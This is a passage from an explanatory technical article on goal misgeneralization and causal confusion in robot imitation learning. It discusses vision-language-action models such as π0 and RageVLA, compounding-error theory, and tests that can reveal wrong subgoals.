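They also used a real arm with two cameras. One set of demonstrations showed one object from the first camera, and the other set showed a different object from the second. After training on both sets, π0 tended to choose the object it had seen from the current camera rather than the one named in the instruction. The shortcut score below runs from 0 to 1, and success is measured on crossed pairings, where the instruction names the object that training showed from the other camera.

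| Training data | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The remedy in the second row is more interesting because the model applied what it learned to objects that the new demonstrations never showed from the other camera. The demonstrations showed that the camera angle could change while the task stayed the same, and the model applied this to the first two objects as well. As with the coin positions in CoinRun, the training data did not have to cover every case.

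A model can tie objects to skills as well as to places. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained real robot arms to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 cm. The π0.5 model performed both tasks almost perfectly but could not reliably rotate the banana. The researchers also designed a model that processes the object's location separately from the skill, and it could reliably rotate the banana.

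### Re-laying out the scenes

The direct remedy is to move the objects in the training data. Fei and colleagues had retrained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered recordings, with changes such as new camera angles and lighting, but they left out moved targets because they could not generate reliable movements for them. Singh and Kanjilal, who developed RageVLA and report its results themselves, found a way to do this in simulation:

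1. Cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approach, grasp and place, and assign each phase the object it acts on.
2. Express the gripper's path in each phase relative to that object.
3. Put the objects at random positions and angles, and move each piece of the path along with its object.
4. Join the pieces, run the result in the simulator and keep it only if the task succeeds.

Singh and Kanjilal generated about 133,000 training runs by copying demonstrations with the objects moved. For example, if the bottle was at (40, 10) on the table, in centimetres, and the gripper closed at (40, 12), then in a copy with the bottle at (15, 30), the gripper closes at (15, 32). "Grasp the bottle" fits both runs, unlike "go to (40, 12)", so each new layout is evidence against the fixed position as the subgoal. Singh and Kanjilal also moved tasks to other simulated rooms and tables and reworded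 the instructions.

An engineer decides that the object is what matters by stating, in the first step, which object each phase acts on. The method does not learn this from the demonstrations, and the generated data repeat the engineer's decision thousands of times. This seems harmless for groceries, but if a person had put a cup on a particular spot because the table was wobbly elsewhere, the method would still spread the cup's new positions all over the table. Tasks such as picking up "the bowl next to the plate" already needed an exception, with objects moved only a little so that the instruction stays true.

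In RageVLA, a separate network turns the camera image into a list of objects and their positions, accurate to about 3 mm. The part that controls the arm receives this list along with a summary of the images, so Singh and Kanjilal could change the list without changing the images. They gave each object another object's position in the list and ran 200 grocery tasks for each condition.

| Object list | Success, original layouts | Success, swapped layouts |
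|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Positions shuffled | 21.5% | 3% |
| Removed | 96.5% | 69% |

A policy that replayed a stored movement would have done well in the original layouts whatever the list contained. The drop to 21.5% shows that RageVLA normally goes where the list places the object. However, when the policy had no list and had to rely on the images (last row), it did better in the original layouts than in swapped ones. It may still have some memory of the usual places, since about 30% of the attempts at new layouts moved the objects only a short way.

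Singh and Kanjilal also moved the target by measured distances and gave π0.5 the same test. Each pair of figures is for movement along the table's two axes.

| Distance | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 91% / 92% | 98% / 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% / 61% | 88% / 94% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% / 18.5% | 90.5% / 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% / 7% | 86.5% / 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% / 0% | 44.5% / 26% |

Half of the runs at 35 cm and a tenth of those at 28 cm along the second axis were impossible for any policy, for example because the object was out of reach. π0.5 had neither the new layouts nor the object list, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to RageVLA's advantage.

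RageVLA's developers never varied the colours or textures of objects in the demonstrations, and on the longest tasks it succeeded with restyled objects only 45% of the time, compared with 81% for OpenVLA and 92% for π0.5. Randomising the layout helps a robot handle moved objects, but an engineer still has to think of the other features that go together in the demonstrations.

### Results from late 2026

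The best systems now score above the near-zero results of 2025, but models trained on LIBERO's standard layouts still have much the same weakness. One such model, *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), scored 93% with reworded instructions but only about 18% with moved objects.

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a general model with 27 billion parameters on LIBERO's tasks, using rewards instead of demonstrations. The model reasons in words before each movement.

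| System | Learned from | Swapped positions | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | standard demonstrations | 21% | 1%, or 26% with the new instruction |
| *HABILIS Brain 0*, September | standard layouts | 18% | 21% |
| RageVLA, November | re-laid-out demonstrations | 59% | 52% |
| Tang and colleagues, November | reward in standard layouts | 58% | 57% |

The model in the last row was trained in the same layouts as π0.5, where going to the usual place would have earned it as much reward as going to the object. Yet swapping positions lowered its success by only 17 points, from 74%, while π0.5 lost 76 points, from 97%. Since the training layouts favoured neither account, the difference must come from each system's starting point and how it learned. Tang and colleagues suggest that their model kept its original ability to interpret an instruction and a scene, and that training by reward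 taught it to act on that interpretation. On this explanation, it started with a better Bayesian prior than π0.5.

General models can also control an arm without such training. Using the same interface and reasoning for as long as they needed, GPT-6 Astra completed 81% of the standard LIBERO tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 76%. Singh and Kanjilal describe another system, ASPIRE, in which a language model writes and debugs a program for each task. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE nearly always succeeds on LIBERO-PRO's tests with moved objects and changed tasks. In one comparison, writing each program took the two most successful models about an hour and cost $12 to $18.

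An overall LIBERO-PRO score can hide a model's failure when objects are moved. OpenVLA scores 52% overall, although it never succeeds when positions are swapped or the task is different. *Beyond Which* (2026) reports an overall score of 62.2% for its model, 8.9 points more than the model it builds on, but that figure alone doesn't show how well the model handles moved objects. A buyer who wants an arm for a kitchen where people move things would need the separate scores for each type of change.

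### A wrong goal or no goal

An arm that closes its gripper on an empty spot may have the goal of reaching that spot, which would be goal misgeneralization. It may instead be replaying a stored movement without a goal, which would be a capability failure. A success rate of zero is consistent with both explanations.

The runs with replaced targets favour the first reading. When an arm has to fetch the butter but puts the soup in the basket, it has still completed a whole task, and the same model can usually pick up butter in the scene where it learned to. This looks like goal misgeneralization as Rohin Shah and colleagues define it, though confirming that the model has the necessary abilities would require a brief round of extra training.

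In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) counted the two kinds of failure separately. They trained several models on two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera angle, then swapped the angles for the test. They counted a run as an attempt at the wrong task if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl's location.

| Model | Success, familiar pairings | Success, crossed pairings | Wrong task attempted, crossed pairings |
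|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

π0 and SmolVLA both did badly on the crossed pairings, but in different ways. π0 went for the wrong bowl almost every time, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, failed 90% of the time without once attempting the wrong task. The first pattern suggests a wrong goal and the second a lack of ability, even though both models had learned from the same demonstrations. (The measure records where the gripper closed and not whether it got hold of anything, so it doesn't prove that π0 was competent at the wrong task.)

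Gerigk and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no new recordings. During training, a second network learns to predict the task from the model's visual features, while the model learns features that make this prediction difficult. The instruction then becomes a more reliable guide to the task than the visual features. With this method, π0 stopped attempting the wrong task in crossed runs, but it completed the right one in only 48% of them. The method was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs kept the shortcut.

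Changing the arm's starting pose gives evidence for the second reading. The object stays in its usual place, so "grasp the object" and "go to the usual place" send the arm to the same spot, and a model that competently pursued either subgoal should succeed. When Fei and colleagues made this change, success fell from 94% to 7% for π0, from 97% to 37% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 95% to 50% for UniVLA, another model of this type. The result for π0 in particular suggests that it repeats a stored movement that works only from the usual start, or at least that it cannot recover from an unfamiliar one.

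The success rate of π0.5 falls gradually with distance, which neither account explains on its own. If the model aimed only at the bottle's old position, it would fail as soon as the bottle lay outside the open gripper. If it aimed competently at the bottle itself, distance would hardly matter within the arm's reach. It succeeded about 60% of the time at 14 cm, so it must partly correct its path using visual input. Its failures at larger distances may well be due to limited capability.

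*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) looks for replayed movements more directly, by comparing the movements themselves. In the tests where the containers' contents were visible, the heavy containers were 8 to 25 times heavier than usual. For the ten commands after the gripper closes, the paper divides the average difference between runs with the heavy and the normal container by the average difference among runs of the same kind. A ratio near 1 means that the extra weight changed nothing. Most models scored between 0.97 and 1.07. Two models lifted the heavier object faster, whereas a person would lift it more slowly.

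Unchanged lifting is weak evidence about goals, since one way of lifting may be good enough for most objects and LIBERO doesn't require a model to learn another. The same comparison would be informative if the arm started from a new position with the object removed. LIBERO's actions are movements relative to the gripper's current position, so an arm that starts 10 cm further left and replays a stored movement will close its gripper about 10 cm to the left of the usual spot. An arm that is aiming for that spot will change its movements and close the gripper there.

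## Why the error appears only after deployment

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example of two policies trained on the same recordings of a driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, while the other receives images of only the road. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

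One policy starts braking when someone is in the road, and the other when the brake light is on. Suppose a recording has 30 frames a second, the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds, and the light follows the pedal by one frame. The brake-light rule is then wrong on only two of each minute's 1,800 frames, the one where the driver starts braking and the one where the driver lets go, so it is right on 99.9% of them. But when this policy drives, nobody presses the pedal to turn the light on, so it never brakes.

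De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, and later papers mostly call it causal confusion. It occurs when a policy relies on something that correlates with the expert's actions but does not cause them.

### Extra information that made policies worse

To produce the effect on purpose, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in five standard control tasks and games. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they printed that action on the screen as a small digit. Experts often repeat an action, so the digit is a good predictor of the next action.

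All the policies had almost no error on demonstrations held out of training. However, those given the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as the others, or never reached it. In Pong, adding a digit that showed the previous action lowered the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score when the policy played.

De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier simulated driving study by Wang and colleagues, in which some policies also saw the car's recent path.

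| Policy | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without | 0.989 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The policy with more information predicted the driver's actions better but drove worse on every measure. The collision counts varied a lot, so the distances are stronger evidence. Causal confusion is a likely explanation, because a car's recent path reveals what the driver was just doing, but the driving study did not test for it.

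Even a careful statistical analysis of the recordings can fail to identify the misleading input. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a task with two genuine causes and one misleading input. Once they took the previous moment into account, all three inputs carried almost no further information about the expert's action (0.013 and 0.019 bits for the causes, 0.027 for the misleading one), because the previous situation and action largely determine the present situation and leave little independent variation to analyse.

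Their remedy therefore relies on experiments:

1. Describe each situation by a list of separate features. For the games, a network compresses each image into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Train one network on the demonstrations while hiding random subsets of the features, so that it contains a policy for every subset.
3. Let some of these policies act and record their rewards. Alternatively, ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.
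4. Estimate from the results how much each feature helps, and keep the useful ones.

Tens of trial runs closed most of the gap on MountainCar and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit. Asking the expert also helped on the two simpler tasks but not on the Atari games, where trial runs worked much better. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

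### What held-out demonstrations can measure

Developers usually test a policy by checking how well it predicts demonstrations held out of training. This works well for detecting memorisation of the training data. But the held-out demonstrations come from the same people, places and starting positions as the training ones. If the demonstrator never enters a situation where two decompositions lead to different actions, both get the same score, however many demonstrations are held out.

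If such situations do occur, the test has to be large enough to include some. The table gives the chance that a test contains none, assuming episodes are independent.

| Test episodes | 1 in 100 is distinguishing | 1 in 10,000 is distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.995 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.37 |

If 1 in 100 runs includes a situation where the decompositions diverge, 10,000 runs of the product will include about 100 such situations. A team that tested it on 50 runs would more likely than not have seen none.

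Even a test that includes a few episodes where the decompositions diverge may not reveal the problem. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of ordinary episodes and fails in every episode where they diverge. If 1 in 100 episodes is of this kind, the policy's overall success rate is 89.1%, a drop of 0.9 percentage points. In a test of 300 episodes, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by about 1.7 points. To find the problem, someone would have to look at the failed episodes individually and notice what they had in common.

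These figures also hold only if situations that distinguish the decompositions are as common in deployment as in the test. Such situations are probably rarer in a laboratory where every object has a fixed place than in a family kitchen.

### Held-out scores and a real robot arm

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared models' held-out scores with their performance on a low-cost robot arm. The task was to pick up a green ball between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of model on 12 to 200 demonstrations, scored 82 models on 25 held-out demonstrations, and ran them 930 times on the arm.

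Within each kind of model, those with lower held-out error succeeded more often, but only because training on more demonstrations improved both error and success rate. Among models trained on the same number of demonstrations, held-out error did not predict which would succeed more often.

Comparing different kinds of model was worse than uninformative. At 200 demonstrations, the ranking by held-out error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success. The kind with the lowest error in the study, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. This comparison is not quite fair, because Cowling averaged each model's error over the number of steps it carries out before planning again, and errors grow further into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 both use 50 steps, so their errors are comparable:

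| Model, 200 demonstrations | Held-out error | Success, all runs | Success, runs where the arm moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4.98 | 38% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 5.11 | 73% | 73% |

Almost all the difference in success came from runs in which SmolVLA never moved the arm from its resting position. Cowling also trained SmolVLA four times on the same 200 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. The four trained models moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten runs, while their held-out errors differed by about 1%.

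An arm that never starts moving shows a capability failure rather than a wrong goal, but the test misses it for much the same reason as with the brake light. Cowling points out that demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Many of the recordings began with the demonstrator sitting still for a moment. "Stay still while the arm is at rest" is correct for nearly all of those frames and wrong only when the movement begins. When Cowling cut these pauses from the training data for Diffusion Policy, success rose from 2 in 40 runs to 34 in 70. The held-out scores had not predicted this improvement.

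### Compounding error

A policy that imitates recorded demonstrations well can also perform badly in use because its errors compound. A small mistake can take it to a situation unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the task's length.

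Let T be the number of steps and ε the policy's average probability of a mistake per step in the situations the expert visits. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. A simple case reaches this limit. With 100 steps and ε = 0.001, suppose all the risk falls on the first step, so the policy makes a mistake there with probability 0.1. If it never recovers, it receives the full penalty on all 100 steps in one run out of ten, an average of 10 per run. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be 0.1.

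Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The first policy learns from demonstrations. Then the policy acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reaches, and a new policy learns from all the data so far. This repeats for many rounds, so the training data come to include the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to. The extra loss then grows in proportion to uTε, plus a constant, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover quickly, u is small and the extra loss no longer grows with the square of T.

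Theory since 2024 has changed this picture considerably. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the learner chooses from a finite set of policies that includes the expert's. With n demonstrations, total rewards between 0 and R, and N candidate policies, the shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

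8R × log(2N/δ) / n

The bound does not depend directly on the length of the task. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R and the bound grow with the length of the task, but not with its square. DAgger can't improve on this in general when the policy uses the same rule at every step, as most trained networks do. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length.

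Asking the expert may still be worth the effort. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that it can beat plain imitation when the expert's effort is measured per labelled situation instead of per complete run, provided that mistakes are easy to recover from.

Robots have a harder problem because their actions are continuous quantities, such as forces and angles. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen when the learned policy is smooth and deterministic, even if the physical system naturally settles after a disturbance. Policies that commit to several actions at a time or choose between distinct options can avoid this exponential growth in their examples, and so can ordinary policies if the demonstrations are varied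 enough. Another option is to round the actions to a fixed set of values. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) proves that the error then grows at most quadratically, under assumptions about stability and smoothness.

### Perfect imitation with the wrong subgoals

Compounding error starts with a mistake in copying the demonstrator, but an agent with the wrong subgoal decomposition can copy the demonstrator perfectly and still fail in a new situation. In the maze with one doorway, an agent whose first subgoal is the doorway makes the same moves as the demonstrator from every start in the left room. Its per-step error rate ε is 0, so the compounding-error bound T²ε is also 0, and it could repeat the task indefinitely without drifting. If someone then opened a better doorway, the agent would still go to the old one.

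Foster and colleagues' bound doesn't rule this out, because it concerns reward in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, and the wrong decomposition gets the same reward there as the right one. DAgger would not correct the error either. The agent never leaves the expert's path, so the expert only provides actions for states that the demonstrations already cover.

Foster and colleagues make this point formally with an example that includes a "revealing" state, where the expert's action would immediately show which of two policies the expert follows. The expert never visits that state, so neither plain imitation nor DAgger uses it. A learner that deliberately visits it can identify the right policy after a handful of episodes. They describe the example as somewhat contrived, but a table whose plate is in the dishwasher is an everyday equivalent.

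The two problems can also combine, because a slip may create a situation in which the decompositions diverge. Suppose the table-setting robot that treats a person's habitual order as a rule knocks the plate out of reach once in 200 runs. The person never does this, so no demonstration covers what follows. Over 10,000 runs, the robot will be left waiting with the bowl about 50 times because it has not placed the plate. An engineer who looked only at the slips might improve the gripper, which would make the waiting rarer but leave the wrong rule in place.

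The brake-light policy is more vulnerable because its own actions control the light. If it touches the brake by accident, the light comes on and it keeps braking, even on an empty road. DAgger should work well here because when the car rolls towards a pedestrian with the light off, the expert answers "brake", which is evidence against the brake-light rule. In De Haan and colleagues' experiments, DAgger did help, but it needed hundreds of expert answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match what their own method achieved with far fewer.

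The exponential result also relies on an ambiguity. In their proof, Simchowitz and colleagues consider two possible pairs of an expert and a physical system, and give the learner too little data to tell which pair is real. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well therefore makes one of the two systems unstable, and its small errors grow in that system.

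### Goal-environment ambiguity

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines when training cannot separate two goals. Let U be the goal that developers reward and V another goal, both functions that score outcomes. Let S be the set of conditions available in training. The training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between U and V if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition in S.

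The ambiguity is harmless if the goals U and V never diverge. V diverges substantially from U if, under some possible condition, every policy that is optimal for V scores very poorly on U. In the maze with a badge reader, for example, U could be "check in, then reach the goal" and V could be "reach the goal". Adding a second door would make them diverge.

Their lemma connects this to goal misgeneralization. Suppose training may produce any agent that is optimal for U under every condition in S, and the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V. Then training may produce an agent that pursues V under new conditions. To prove this, they take an agent that is optimal for V everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, it is also optimal for U throughout S, so training may produce it. Because the goals diverge, it does very badly by U under some conditions outside S.

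The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumptions. One is that the training process is indifferent, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of the agents that are optimal in training. Real training methods have inductive biases, which could make the intended goal much more or much less likely than the other. The lemma also assumes ideal agents that choose an optimal policy for every condition, and it gives no threshold for doing "very badly". It shows that the failure is possible but doesn't estimate how probable it is.

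The lemma shows why picking the model with the best held-out score does not prevent this error. If the held-out data come from S, agents that pursue U and agents that pursue V are equally optimal on them, so the score gives developers no basis for choosing between the two.

### Tests that can find the error

The table compares four kinds of test on the brake-light policy and on the robot that treats a habitual order as a rule.

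| Test | Brake-light policy | Robot that waits for the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Score it on more demonstrations | about 99.9% correct | fully correct |
| Let it act in ordinary conditions | fails at the first pedestrian | succeeds until it drops a plate |
| Change its input | brakes if the image shows the light on and an empty road | stops if the plate is missing from the image |
| Construct the situation | brakes if someone wires the light to stay on | waits if the plate is in the dishwasher |

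Running the policy is the most general of these tests, because the tester doesn't need to guess in advance what might be wrong. It finds errors that show up through the policy's own behaviour, such as an arm that never starts. But each run on a real robot takes minutes of someone's attention, and testing a car around real pedestrians would endanger them. Running the policy in the usual scenes also reveals little about a decomposition that works perfectly in them.

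Changing the input is cheaper and can work on recordings. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write the requirement as

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

where a is the action, u the feature that should determine it, such as an object's shape and position, and v a feature that shouldn't matter, such as the background. A tester can keep u fixed, change v and see whether the action changes. RageVLA's developers did the reverse when they shuffled the positions in its object list to check that the arm used them.

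*What Matters, When?* (2026) uses such a diagnosis to find which visual cue misleads a robot and when the mistake starts to affect its behaviour. The timing matters because a policy may attend to the wrong thing for a while without doing anything wrong. If editing the image changes the policy's action, the result is still inconclusive, because an edit can simply confuse the policy, as the upside-down view confused the agent in the sphere world. The tester should check that similar edits elsewhere in the image don't change the action.

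Constructed situations give the clearest results when they differ from training only in the suspected feature. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot task of packing a fast-food order. During training, seeing one remaining burger meant it was time to pack the fries. When the researchers started a run with only one burger on the tray, the models skipped the first step, as if they had already packed a burger. They had learned the subgoal "one burger is left" instead of "a burger is packed".

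The same researchers tested whether models understand words such as "red" and "top" by combining familiar instructions with familiar positions in new ways. One model, GR00T N1.6, chose the right object every time when the instruction gave a location, but only 5% of the time when it gave a colour, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that the model had learned a specific wrong rule, and the researchers traced it to the word "red", which triggered the downward movement that had led to the red object in training. π0.5 scored 70% for "red" and 35% for "blue" and often stopped early, which looks more like confusion than a consistent wrong goal.

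Changing how a run begins is often the easiest intervention, because someone has to set up the scene anyway. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use such changes to decide which features a policy should ignore, without asking the expert more questions or knowing the reward. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never discards a feature that influences the expert. They applied it to two simple control tasks, which don't show how well it works on camera images.

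### Thinking of the rival explanation

Testing a robot with changed inputs or constructed situations requires someone to suspect a particular rival decomposition. The researchers who started a run with one burger had to consider that the robot might be using the number of burgers as a cue. If they had changed the lighting, the tray or the order of the drinks instead, the robot might have passed.

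There are too many possible combinations of features to test them all. De Haan and colleagues used 30 features for Pong, which form about a billion subsets that the expert might be responding to. They needed few trials only because they assumed that each feature's contribution could be estimated separately. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, a 2025 paper on the robot-learning method Causal-ACT, each image becomes 153,600 numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't try every subset.

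Correctly guessing which feature is misleading makes the problem much smaller. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes it is the expert's previous action, so its method can work from recordings alone, with no trial runs or search through feature subsets. The method would not help if the misleading feature were a burger count or a plate.

An automatic search is also limited by its representation of the situation. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs together, so that no single number represented the misleading input, their method did worse. A search over the contents of an image could not find "the tap has run into the can", because that is a fact about the past that the image may not show. Searching for disagreement between policies will also miss a wrong rule that all of them learned.

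Running the policy can reveal a rival decomposition that nobody thought of, but only if the tester recognises the mistake. For example, a robot that carries a full can to the tap before watering the plant still waters the plant, so a tester who records only the final result will count the run as a success.
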